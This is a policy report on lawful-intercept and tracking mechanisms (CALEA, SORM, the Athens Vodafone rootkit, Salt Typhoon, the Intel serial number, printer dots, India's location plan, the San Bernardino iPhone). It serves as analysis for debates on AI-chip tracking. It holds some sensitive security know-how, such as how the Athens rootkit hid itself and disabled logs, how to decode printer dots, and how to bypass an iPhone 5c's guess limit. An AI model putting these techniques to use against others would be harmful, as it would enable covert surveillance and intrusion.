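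- They leave out intelligence wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), as U.S. Courts' *2024 Wiretap Report* (2025) makes clear. One large FISA programme, which targets foreigners abroad without individual warrants, has been growing. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report* describes another rise in its targets.
- They exclude orders for call-identifying information alone, which CALEA also makes easier to carry out and which does not need anyone to listen.

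It is also impossible to know how many wiretaps there would have been in the same years without CALEA. If digital networks would have ended most wiretapping, then even a flat count represents surveillance that the Act made possible. Supporters would agree, since that was its purpose. The reports do show that building in the capability was not enough to cause a sharp rise in criminal wiretaps. They give less reassurance that judges limit wiretapping. The Washington Times (2016) reported that courts refused none of the 4,148 requests in 2015. Prosecutors may prepare their applications carefully, or judges may approve nearly anything, and the count does not show which explanation is right.

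### SORM: wiretapping without the phone company

Russia requires operators to install a system called SORM, from the Russian for "system of operative-search measures". An officer of the security service or another agency enters targets directly from a remote terminal connected to equipment in the operator's network. This equipment must hide the resulting data from the operator's employees. The terminal automatically receives data including the text of a target's messages, the numbers the target dials and any change in the phone's location. Operators must also maintain databases of their subscribers and the services they use, keep this information for three years, and let the security services search it remotely.

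Russian law requires a judge's approval for a wiretap, with exceptions for emergencies, but the officer does not have to show the approval to the operator.

| | United States under CALEA | Russia under SORM, as of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the tap? | An employee of the carrier | An officer at a remote terminal |
| Who outside the agency sees the order? | The judge and the carrier | The judge |
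| Can the carrier's staff see who the targets are? | Yes | No |
| Who keeps a record of taps? | The carrier | The equipment keeps none |

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Russia's SORM wiretapping rules in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* on 4 December 2015. Zakharov, a St Petersburg editor who also worked for a press-freedom group, had sued three mobile operators in Russia and lost because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his calls. The European court let him challenge the system without that proof because SORM could reach every mobile user in Russia and people who suspected a tap had no effective way to find out. By contrast, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign-intelligence law in 2013 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications.

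The court accepted that Russia had legitimate reasons to intercept calls. Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court* (2016) lists national security, public safety and the prevention of crime among them. The dispute was over safeguards. Woods (2015), a law professor, sets out the minimum the court expects. The law must define the offences that justify a tap and the people police may target, limit how long the tap lasts, and provide rules for using, sharing and destroying the intercepted material.

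The court unanimously found that Russia had violated the right to private life. Russian judges did not properly test whether there was reasonable suspicion against the target, and an emergency procedure with too few safeguards let officers begin tapping without a judge's approval. The court's main concern with the hardware was that direct access gave officers the technical means to bypass judges altogether. The equipment kept no logs, so supervisors had no record of unlawful taps. Subjects usually did not learn of a tap unless prosecutors used the results against them.

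The ruling was about the system's design, since it did not depend on proof that anyone had listened to Zakharov or on a count of abuses. It makes the surveillance objection more precise: a hardware access mechanism is most dangerous when the agency using it can also bypass everyone who might notice. Russia kept SORM. In 2016 it passed a law requiring operators to store the contents of calls and messages for up to six months, and in 2022 it ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

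### Vodafone Greece, 2004 to 2005

The best-documented takeover of a lawful-intercept interface took place in Athens at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, which used switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs it from parliamentary testimony and technical records. For a lawful tap, staff normally entered a court order into a management program, and a second program inside the switch then copied the target's calls to a police line. Each program kept its own list of taps, so an auditor could compare the lists to find any tap without a request.

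Vodafone received the copying program in January 2003 as part of a routine upgrade, but had not bought the management program. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that activating the feature would have cost an operator millions of dollars. The network could therefore copy calls, but Vodafone's staff lacked the screens and records that would have let them see this happening.

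In early August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed about 6,500 lines of their own code in three switches. They avoided restarting the switches by using a feature that lets engineers repair a switch while it carries calls. The code altered 29 of roughly 1,760 software modules and operated the copying program directly. When a target made or received a call, the switch sent a copy of the call to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones, where the intruders could listen or record. It also texted the target's location to these phones.

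Much of the code existed to hide the rest. It stored the target numbers in a part of memory that other software did not use, and it removed itself from the list of running programs. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it also falsified the checksums technicians used to detect altered code. An operator could type a harmless command followed by six spaces to switch off the activity log and the alarm that would have reported that the log was off.

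The roughly 100 phones on the list belonged to the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, and his wife; the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice; the mayor of Athens; senior military and police officials; peace activists; journalists; and an employee of the US embassy. Investigators never found any recordings, so nobody knows how many calls the intruders heard.

The intruders were discovered after they updated their code on 24 January 2005 and mistakenly stopped some text messages from another operator from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate the failed messages, and Ericsson's engineers found the hidden numbers in periodic copies of the switch's memory. On 4 March, after the taps had run for almost seven months, they told Vodafone that someone had planted software in its network.

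Vodafone's chief executive had the code removed within days, which probably warned the intruders before police could trace their phones. On 9 March, Vodafone's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, was found dead in an apparent suicide that investigators could not connect to the affair. Vodafone later wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitors' books on its usual schedule. The government disclosed the wiretapping in February 2006, and the Greek communications-privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million that December. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American intelligence officer.

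Strictly, the tapping at Vodafone was theft, so it is evidence for the security claim. But the people whose phones were tapped were still under secret surveillance, possibly by a foreign government. The case also weakens the assurance that an unused feature is harmless, because no one at Vodafone was lawfully using the copying program. Greece's decree on procedures for lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005, the day Vodafone told the government about the taps.

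Defenders of lawful intercept can draw a different lesson, because the complete Ericsson product, which Vodafone ordered that October, kept an independent list that might have exposed the taps. Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, a note that accompanied the article, reports that Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, saw the affair as proof that built-in interfaces attract abuse. Another security researcher, Steven Bellovin, agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure. Both readings fit the facts, although a second list helps only if intruders cannot edit it too.

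### Salt Typhoon and the American carriers

In autumn 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone and internet companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Investigators call the group Salt Typhoon. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was the subject of court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. The FBI repeated this account in April 2025 when it asked the public for tips. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) covered the appeal and reported that the campaign had hit at least nine American firms and lasted two years.

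The hackers reached the CALEA systems but did not necessarily enter the networks through them, a senior FBI official said in December 2024, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). This differs from the common account, in which CALEA's interface was the way in. At two of the companies, forensic analysis showed the hackers exploring other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. They exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Without CALEA, the carriers would still have suffered a serious breach, and the hackers could have taken call records. The interface also exposed a collection of material about people the US government was watching.

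Such material is valuable even if it contains no conversations. Wiretap orders under CALEA include those against suspected foreign agents, so Beijing could learn from a list of targets which of its spies the FBI had identified. The official would not say which intelligence systems the hackers had reached. In their joint statement, the agencies did not say whether the copied material included intercepted calls, and they did not report that the group had started its own taps. Claims that China used CALEA to listen to Americans at will therefore go beyond what officials have confirmed.

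Detection was poor. Many of the breached systems did not keep adequate logs, and in December 2024 officials could not say that they had removed the hackers. The inadequate logging matters to the argument about secrecy because CALEA relies on the carrier's records to reveal unauthorised taps.

The FCC responded in January 2025 by ruling that a section of CALEA requiring carriers to prevent unauthorised taps obliged them to secure their entire networks, with measures such as multifactor authentication and replacing default passwords. EPIC, a privacy group, supported the ruling. In November 2025, under a new chairman, the commission withdrew it, with one commissioner dissenting. The majority held that the section covered only interception within a carrier's switching premises, and that carriers' voluntary commitments had achieved more. In July 2026, GAO concluded that the withdrawal was itself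 a rule, which the FCC should have sent to Congress for review.

By late 2026 the carriers had made promises, but CALEA still imposed no network-wide security duty. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reported that two senior senators had introduced a bill in September that would create voluntary standards, and that federal officials were warning that Salt Typhoon remained a threat. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) disclosed that CISA had withheld a June 2022 report describing "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it could have led Congress to impose standards in time.

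Better security at the carriers would not protect all wiretap data, because agencies also store what the carriers send them. In February 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on the network it uses to manage wiretaps. The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. According to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026), the intruders had exploited the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider. In its notice to Congress, the Justice Department did not identify the intruders or specify what they had taken.

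### What the access has produced

Supporters can weigh these failures against the results in court. U.S. Courts reported that wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions by the end of that year. The conviction figure understates the total because trials take time, and prosecutors reported another 1,217 convictions from earlier years' wiretaps. Federal law requires wiretap applicants to explain why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. If judges apply that test seriously, many of these cases would have been hard to make without a wiretap. The reports do not record what other evidence prosecutors had, so they do not show whether this is true.

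The same report gives some support to police complaints about encryption. Officers encountered it in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not decipher the messages in 486 of them, or 28% of all the wiretaps authorised. Access to the network therefore no longer guarantees access to what people say, although those 486 wiretaps may still have yielded other calls that officers could understand.

Supporters also argue that a wiretap law need not lead to a system like SORM. The United States has had CALEA for more than thirty years, and it still requires a carrier's employee to start each tap and publishes a count of criminal wiretaps. This argument is sound on official abuse but weaker on theft, since the intruders in Athens did not need a warrant or an employee's consent, and American legal safeguards did not keep Salt Typhoon out of the wiretap systems.

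Encryption between the callers' devices would have protected the Greek ministers' conversations even from someone who controlled the switch. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that such encryption would also make lawful wiretaps very difficult. Mobile networks usually encrypt only the radio link to the nearest base station, leaving the call readable inside the network, where police and intruders can copy it. In December 2024, federal agencies were urging phone companies to use more encryption to keep Salt Typhoon out (Fortune, 2024).

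## Serial numbers, printer dots and phone location

Encrypting the Greek ministers' calls would not have hidden where their phones were or which numbers they were calling. Some hardware features collect only that kind of information, and they are the closest precedents for tracking AI chips. In 1999 Intel announced that each of its new processors would contain a serial number. By then, makers of colour laser printers had been marking pages with a code for years without telling their customers. In 2025 Indian phone companies asked their government for satellite tracking that users could not switch off.

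### Intel's processor serial number

In January 1999 Intel disclosed that each of its forthcoming Pentium III processors would contain a unique serial number. The idea appears to have been Intel's own, not a government's. In a March 1999 briefing, *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs*, company spokesman Howard High (2000) told PC makers that the serial number was a first step towards security on the internet, and that companies could also use it to keep track of their own computers.

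Fred Langa, a columnist for InformationWeek, explained that the processor's serial number was 96 bits long and that any program written to request it could read it. The program ran an instruction called CPUID, which reports what kind of processor a computer has. The first 32 bits gave the model, and the other 64 distinguished one chip from another, enough for about 18 billion billion chips. A website had to get a program onto the visitor's computer to read the number and send it back, because the processor did not send it anywhere by itself.

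Websites already recognised visitors with cookies, small files that a site leaves on a visitor's computer. But each site could read only its own cookies, and users could delete them. In *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), the American Civil Liberties Union objected that a single number used by every site would make it much easier to catalogue what people did online. Two companies that had never dealt with each other could use it to match their records on the same customer.

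The number was less useful for security than Intel suggested. As the cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out that January, a website had to trust a program on the visitor's computer to report the number correctly, and a dishonest visitor could alter the program. Remote attestation avoids this problem because the chip signs its answer with a key that the user can't copy. Like Clipper, the serial number would have worked best on people who took no precautions.

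On 25 January the privacy groups EPIC, Junkbusters and Privacy International announced a boycott of the Pentium III under the slogan "Big Brother Inside". Intel responded the same day by changing the default so that computers would not transmit the number. Junkbusters' president, Jason Catlett, called the change "better" but said he still had to see the technical details, according to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999). Three days later the organisers met Intel's executives for two hours and decided that its software patch did not resolve their concerns, Tech Monitor reported.

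The dispute was now over whether the serial number was really off. A program could stop the chip from revealing the number, but only until the computer restarted, so Intel's patch disabled it again at each start. CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported that by mid-February privacy groups were accusing the company of having misled the public about the change. Later that month the German magazine *c't* described a way for software to turn the number back on without the user noticing. In March a Canadian firm, Zero-Knowledge Systems, demonstrated a program that crashed the computer and read the number during the restart, before Intel's patch had run.

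PC makers could do better by disabling the serial number in the firmware that runs before any other program. On 26 February, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to make PC makers disable the number securely on chips they already had. The groups also wanted the FTC to stop shipments of computers with the number, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). The FTC did not order a recall.

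Most of these complaints were about companies, and governments were involved only indirectly, because police or intelligence agencies could demand the companies' records. Gladman (1999), in *The Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number*, a report for a British civil-liberties group, pointed to people in repressive countries who write under pseudonyms to avoid persecution. He also accepted that pseudonyms carry risks for society, and wanted a balance in how the feature was controlled. That November, a European Parliament advisory panel that had been studying electronic surveillance asked members to consider legal measures to keep such chips out of Europeans' computers.

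In April 2000 Intel said that its next processor, the Pentium 4, would not have a serial number. There is no documented case of a government tracing anyone with the number, but it was on the market too briefly for that to be strong evidence that governments would not use it. The episode is better evidence for the claim about trust, because fear of tracking was enough to make Intel change a default within days and drop the feature within about fifteen months, even though the Pentium III sold well. It is harder to say how much privacy the withdrawal saved, because network cards already had unique addresses, and in March 1999 it emerged that Microsoft's Office 97 had been writing those addresses into users' documents.

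### How a page identifies its printer

Intel announced its serial number before selling it, but printer makers gave buyers no such chance to object. In November 2004, PC World reported that several companies "quietly encode" an identifying number on every page from their colour laser printers and copiers. EFF quoted this passage when it began investigating. Xerox told the magazine that it had pioneered the technique about twenty years earlier, to calm fears that people would use its colour copiers to print money.

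The marks are yellow dots less than a millimetre wide, repeated across the page. They are almost invisible on white paper but look dark under blue light. EFF collected test pages from supporters and, with volunteers, worked out the pattern used by one product line, Xerox's DocuColor. It announced the result in October 2005 in *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*.

EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid 15 columns wide and 8 rows high. Each column is a binary number. The seven lower rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the reader adds up the rows that have a dot. The main columns, counted from the left, are these:

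| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Check dots for the rows |
| 2 | Minute |
| 5 | Hour |
| 6, 7 and 8 | Day, month and year |
| 11 to 14 | Serial number, two digits in each column |

For a page printed at 12:50, the minute column has dots in the rows for 32, 16 and 2, which add up to 50. The hour column has dots for 8 and 4. The top row is used to check for errors, and the printer adds a dot there whenever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots. The minute column has three dots, so it doesn't get another, while the hour column has two and gets a third. The first column checks the rows in the same way. If a speck of dust looks like a dot, one row and one column will both have an even number of dots, and the false dot is where they cross.

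The dots do not contain anyone's name, so an investigator who has the serial number also needs the printer itself, or the maker's or seller's records of who bought it, and then has to work out who was using it at 12:50. The company that holds the records therefore has some control over the tracking, as a telephone carrier has over a wiretap. However, nobody needs to choose a target beforehand, because every page already has the code when the investigator picks it up.

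### Did the printer codes spread beyond counterfeiting?

The printer codes had a genuine original purpose, which was to let the US Secret Service trace counterfeiters, *Advocates crack printer identifier code* reported in October 2005. Dutch police had used a printer code in the same way in 2004. EFF warned that a government could also use the codes to identify people who printed leaflets criticising it. Its lawyer Lee Tien was equally worried that the codes had come from private dealings between officials and manufacturers. The Secret Service said it used the codes only against counterfeiting, but no US statute limited it to that use.

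The arrest of Reality Winner in June 2017 is the best-known supposed example of function creep. Winner, who worked for a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, had printed a classified report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to the news site The Intercept.

The FBI's affidavit describes how investigators identified Winner and does not mention yellow dots. The Intercept had shown the government a copy of the report while checking the story. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of a secure building. The NSA's computer records showed that six people had printed it, and only Winner had used a work computer to exchange e-mail with The Intercept. When agents questioned her at home, she admitted taking the report.

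After The Intercept published its scanned copy, Robert Graham, a security researcher, enlarged the pages, found the pattern of dots and decoded it with EFF's guide. It gave a printer serial number and a time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017, the same date as in the affidavit. Many commentators concluded that the dots had led investigators to Winner. That is possible, because the government had the copy before it arrested her, and an affidavit need not list every technique investigators tried. But the printing records were enough to identify her without the dots, and no court paper shows that anyone in government read them. The case proves that a leaked page can identify its printer, but not that officials have used an anti-counterfeiting code to find a leaker.

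There is therefore little evidence of function creep in printers, though this may be because of secrecy. Police who traced a leaflet through its dots could credit an informant or a search instead, and the defendant might never learn that the dots were used. In 2008 the European commissioner for justice, Franco Frattini, told a member of the European Parliament that the dots might violate the right to privacy, even though no specific law covered them.

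Later research made the dots easier to read and to defeat. Slides from a hackers' conference, *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), show that two years after EFF's success, the team had partly decoded the date and time on Epson and Konica Minolta pages but not the serial number. Canon's pattern appeared "highly chaotic". In 2013 the computer scientists Joost van Beusekom, Faisal Shafait and Thomas Breuel tested automatic methods on 1,264 scans from 132 printers. Their software could tell with 91% accuracy whether two pages came from the same machine. This comparison works even on a code nobody has decoded, so someone trying to link two anonymous letters would not need the government's help.

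In 2018 Timo Richter and colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden released free software that reads several of the dot patterns and can hide a printer's code by adding more yellow dots to the page. Leakers and counterfeiters who know about the dots can now protect themselves, but people who have never heard of them, probably including most owners of colour laser printers, are still exposed.

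### India's plan for satellite location that stays on

Printer dots record when a page was printed on a machine that rarely moves, but a phone moves with its user all day. The network operator always knows roughly where the phone is, because the network has to route calls through the right tower. The operator can locate the phone more precisely by comparing the signals that reach several towers. Estimates of the accuracy vary widely. EFF's *Mobile Phones* gives about a kilometre for a common method that uses at least three towers. Nikhil Pahwa, an Indian digital-rights advocate quoted in *India government’s attempts to mandate 24/7 phone tracking face pushback* (Mohan, 2025), gives 50 to 150 metres for India.

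Satellites do better because the phone can measure its distance from each of them very accurately. A GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time, and the phone calculates:

distance = speed of light × travel time of the signal

The phone needs signals from four satellites because it has to work out four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A timing error of ten billionths of a second shifts a measured distance by three metres. In assisted GPS, or A-GPS, the mobile network sends the phone the time and the satellites' positions so it can find the satellites faster. Business Today (2025) reports a precision of up to one metre under ideal conditions. Phones are more often accurate to about five metres under an open sky, and they are less accurate indoors.

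The difference matters most in a crowded city, where a circle with a radius of 100 metres covers about 31,400 square metres and can include hundreds of homes. A circle with a radius of five metres covers 79 square metres, about the size of one flat.

In May 2011 the Indian government changed carriers' licences to require that, within two years, they locate half of urban phones to within 50 metres and 95% to within 300 metres. The Lok Sabha's *Location based Services* (2015), a minister's parliamentary answer, describes the terms. Carriers were at first to supply locations only for numbers that officials specified, but within three years they were to add a location to the record of every mobile call. The system would thus go from following suspects to keeping records on everyone. This was not function creep, because the original order contained the whole timetable, but someone who read only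 about the first stage could easily have missed the planned expansion.

The minister told parliament in *Location Based Services* (2014) that carriers had complained of technical and financial obstacles, and the government declined to share the cost. In 2025 the carriers' trade body, the Cellular Operators Association of India, proposed a solution that would cost them less. It told the government that precise locations would be possible only if officials ordered phone makers to keep A-GPS on and prevent users from turning it off. Reuters revealed the proposal on 5 December in a report that Dawn also published as *India weighs greater phone-location surveillance; Apple, Google and Samsung protest* (2025).

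Police reasonably wanted precise locations when they made a legal request about someone under investigation, for example to find a kidnapper in a block of flats. Some phones display a message when the network asks for their position, and the carriers wanted makers to disable it because a target who sees it knows that security agencies are following them. But the message is also the only check on the system that does not depend on the carrier or the government. Without it, a journalist whom an officer was tracking improperly would have no way to find out.

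Apple, Google and Samsung opposed the plan. In a confidential letter that July, the lobby group that represents Apple and Google called it a "regulatory overreach" with no precedent anywhere. The group said the tracking would endanger phone users such as soldiers, judges and journalists, partly because an outsider might steal the data. Amnesty International was more concerned about the state. It told Reuters reporters Vengattil and Kalra that location data can expose confidential sources who meet journalists and human-rights groups.

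The measure's permanent, compulsory tracking had no precedent, as claimed, but the underlying technique did. Osmocom, a project that develops open-source software for mobile networks, describes a protocol that lets a GSM (second-generation) network request a phone's satellite position without any app on the phone being able to see the request. GSM phones do not check that a network is genuine, so anyone with a fake base station can make the same request. Under the Indian proposal, a phone would always have had its position available to send.

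Some critics described the plan as more extreme than what Reuters reported. The carriers had proposed to keep the location function switched on, and Reuters did not report any plan for phones to send the police a continuous record. One social-media user said that the plan would turn phones into "digital ankle monitors", which report to the authorities all the time. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, told Mohan that police would no longer need to make legal requests for location. That was a prediction, since the proposal was meant to improve the answers to such requests. It was not far-fetched, because the 2011 rules had called for a location in every call record and India's data-protection act of 2023 gives government agencies broad exemptions.

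Gupta and Pahwa both suspected that the carriers were partly protecting their profits. Improving tower-based location requires more towers, which carriers pay for. A-GPS uses equipment the customer has already bought, as does the phone tracking that Bankston and Soltani priced.

The ministries had not decided on the location plan when Reuters reported it on 5 December, and no public decision appears to have followed. The government has backed down on two related measures, but neither reversal settles the question of satellite location. On 3 December, it withdrew an order that would have put a state security app called Sanchar Saathi on every new phone, as Jones (2025) reported in *Indian government uninstalls preloaded security app plan*. In April 2026, it dropped a plan to make phone makers preinstall the app for Aadhaar, the national identity system. 9to5Mac's *India drops plan to force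 Apple to preinstall state owned app* (2026) presents that decision as being about Sanchar Saathi, but the official statement it quotes names the Aadhaar app.

Apple has meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. In early 2026 it added a setting to some iPhones that withholds some of the information networks use to locate a phone, so a carrier may learn only the neighbourhood and not the street address (MacRumors, *iOS 26.3 Adds Privacy Setting to Limit Carrier Location Tracking*, 2026). Emergency services still get the precise location. The setting requires a supported carrier, and Apple's *Limit precise location from cellular networks* lists none in India.

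### Why a record of places can reveal a life

The most influential legal account of what location data reveals comes from a robbery case. In 2011, Detroit police arrested four men over a series of robberies at Radio Shack and T-Mobile shops, and one of them named 15 accomplices. Prosecutors obtained the phone records of one suspect, Timothy Carpenter, with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The records contained 12,898 locations over 127 days, or about 101 a day, and showed his phone near several of the robberies.

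In June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Carpenter v. United States* that the police had conducted a search when they obtained location records from a phone company, and that they generally needed a warrant to do so (McCubbin, 2018). The records held no conversations and belonged to the company. Under earlier rulings, people lost their claim to privacy in information they had given to a business, such as the numbers they dialled. The majority declined to extend that rule to location records because a phone reports its position whenever it is on and people can hardly live without one.

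Chief Justice John Roberts argued that a list of the places a person visits shows what they do there. People carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, so location records can expose an illness, an affair or a political allegiance even if nobody reads their messages. Investigators can also trace the past movements of people nobody suspected when the phone company made the records. Removing the names gives little protection. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of phone records covering 1.5 million people over 15 months.

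Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that cell towers locate phones much less precisely than GPS. Roberts answered that carriers could already place a phone to within 50 metres, in a passage quoted by Outside the Beltway's *Supreme Court Rules That Cell Phone Site Data Is Protected*. Kennedy's objection was fair for Carpenter's own records, which placed him only within areas from one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Even the smallest area equals a circle with a radius of about 320 metres, which is too large to show which doctor someone was visiting. The case for privacy is stronger for satellite location of the kind that India considered.

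The U.S. Supreme Court went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned a man who had robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied data on 19 users without their names. Police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie. Six justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search, even though it covered a short time and Chatrie had turned on the location service himself. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Justice Samuel Alito disagreed about Chatrie's expectation of privacy.

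The ruling also gives figures relevant to whether easier access leads to more surveillance. Google received its first warrant of this kind in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. American wiretaps did not increase comparably after CALEA, probably because officers have to listen to them, while a computer can search location records. The figures don't show how many of these warrants solved a crime, and the Court noted some uncertainty about how often they do. The growth depended on Google keeping the records in one place. In July 2025 the company moved them onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

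### Devices that nobody carries

Much of the reasoning in *Carpenter* depends on people carrying their phones with them. The Court contrasted phones with cars, noting that people "regularly leave their vehicles" but "compulsively carry" their phones. A car's movements therefore reveal less about where its driver goes. A desktop computer's location reveals less still, since a year of readings would give one address. The same is true of a processor in a data centre, which is the kind of hardware current proposals for location checks are meant to cover.

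Some of the Court's other reasons apply even to devices that people do not carry. A record of where every device is kept would still cover people who are not under suspicion, and officials could still search it years later. But if the record shows only an address that the owner has already given to the seller and the tax office, a long history of readings reveals almost nothing more than a single reading.

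A stationary device can also expose people if the record shows what they did with it. Printer dots, for example, can tie a leaflet to a particular machine and the minute it was printed. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had conducted a search when they pointed a heat detector at a house from the street. The agents already knew the address, but they learned from the reading that part of the house was unusually warm, which suggested that someone inside was using lamps to grow marijuana.

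## Locked phones and designs for opening one device at a time

A phone's contents reveal far more than its location, and for the past decade police with a phone and a warrant have often been unable to read them. The best-known dispute over this began after Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, on 2 December 2015 and then died in a shootout. The couple had destroyed their personal phones. The next day the FBI used a search warrant to seize Farook's work phone, a locked iPhone 5c owned by the county government. Nobody seriously disputed the FBI's right to read it.

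### Why the FBI could not guess the passcode

The iPhone encrypted its storage with keys that depended on both the passcode and a 256-bit number built permanently into the processor. Software could make the processor use this number but could not read it, and Apple kept no copy. Investigators therefore could not guess passcodes on a faster computer using a copy of the phone's memory. They had to guess on the phone itself, where each attempt took about 80 milliseconds.

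That would not have protected a four-digit passcode for long:

10,000 codes × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The main obstacle was Apple's operating system, which accepted passcode guesses only through the screen and imposed waits of up to an hour after repeated mistakes. It could also erase the encryption keys after ten wrong guesses, and ten guesses gave the FBI only a one in 1,000 chance of finding a random code. These limits helped protect owners from data theft. Zinkus, Jois and Green (2021) note that criminals routinely steal phones for their data and that police increasingly value the same devices as evidence.

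### What the FBI asked Apple to write

On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help the FBI by providing software that would do three things:

1. Disable the automatic erasure.
2. Let the FBI submit guesses electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless link.
3. Remove any delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself imposed.

The FBI could not write this software alone, because an iPhone runs only system software cryptographically signed by Apple. The phone therefore already had a kind of hardware access mechanism, which Apple controlled. The order allowed Apple to tie the software to the identifier of Farook's phone so that it would run only on that phone. Prosecutors later added that Apple could keep the phone and the software on its premises while the FBI tried passcodes remotely. Apple called the software a backdoor, although the request was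 public and a judge had approved it.

The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court had used it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was and whether the FBI needed the help. Apple replied that the phone company already had the equipment, whereas the FBI wanted Apple to create something new. Apple estimated the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks.

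Apple was more worried about later demands. If a court could make it write this software, Apple asked, what would stop the government from ordering code to turn on a phone's microphone or camera, or to track its user? Tying the software to one phone would not prevent later demands, because another judge could order a version for a different phone. The Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, already had 175 iPhones that his office could not open and said he would want the same help. His statement was good evidence that prosecutors would use the precedent to open more phones, but not that they would use it to turn on microphones, which would require a different order against a person still using the phone.

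On 29 February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, James Orenstein, refused a similar request in a drug case. He ruled that the Act did not let courts impose duties that Congress had considered and not adopted. The San Bernardino court never ruled on Apple's objections. On 21 March, a day before the hearing, prosecutors reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone, and a week later they said it had worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018) reported that the phone held only information about work and nothing about the plot. The FBI could not have known that beforehand, and finding no evidence on a phone can still help rule out accomplices.

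### Had the FBI tried everything?

Whether the FBI needed the company's help was part of the 1977 test, so it mattered whether the Bureau had other options. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) investigated after Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, raised concerns that staff had concealed a way to open the phone. Hess feared that she and the FBI's director, James Comey, had misled Congress as a result. The inspector general found no evidence that they had. The FBI had no way into the phone when Comey testified in February and March, and its statements were accurate when made.

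However, it had not pursued every possibility. The unit leading the search mostly handled criminal evidence and did not ask its partners to check with their outside contractors. The head of another unit, whose classified tools were mainly for national security, began calling contractors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before prosecutors went to court. He already knew that one contractor was almost 90% done with a method for phones of this type. He asked the contractor to make the work a priority, and it presented a solution on 16 March.

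The head of the first unit was frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go forward, and asked his colleague why he had brought in a contractor. Hess described the phone as the "poster child" for the FBI's campaign on encryption. The FBI disputed part of the inspector general's account, saying the contractor had developed the method without prompting.

There had been other possible ways to get the phone's data. Soon after the attack, the county reset the password to Farook's iCloud account at the FBI's request, which stopped the phone from making a new backup that Apple could have handed over. In September 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov, a researcher at Cambridge, showed that anyone with the skill and less than $100 of parts could get around an iPhone 5c's limit of ten guesses by copying its memory and restoring it after every few wrong guesses.

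The Bureau had therefore not properly checked before telling a court that only Apple could help. That is a reason to demand better evidence that new access features are necessary before governments require them, but one successful break-in does not show that police can always manage without them. Comey said the contractor's method did not work on newer iPhones, which enforced the delays in a separate security processor.

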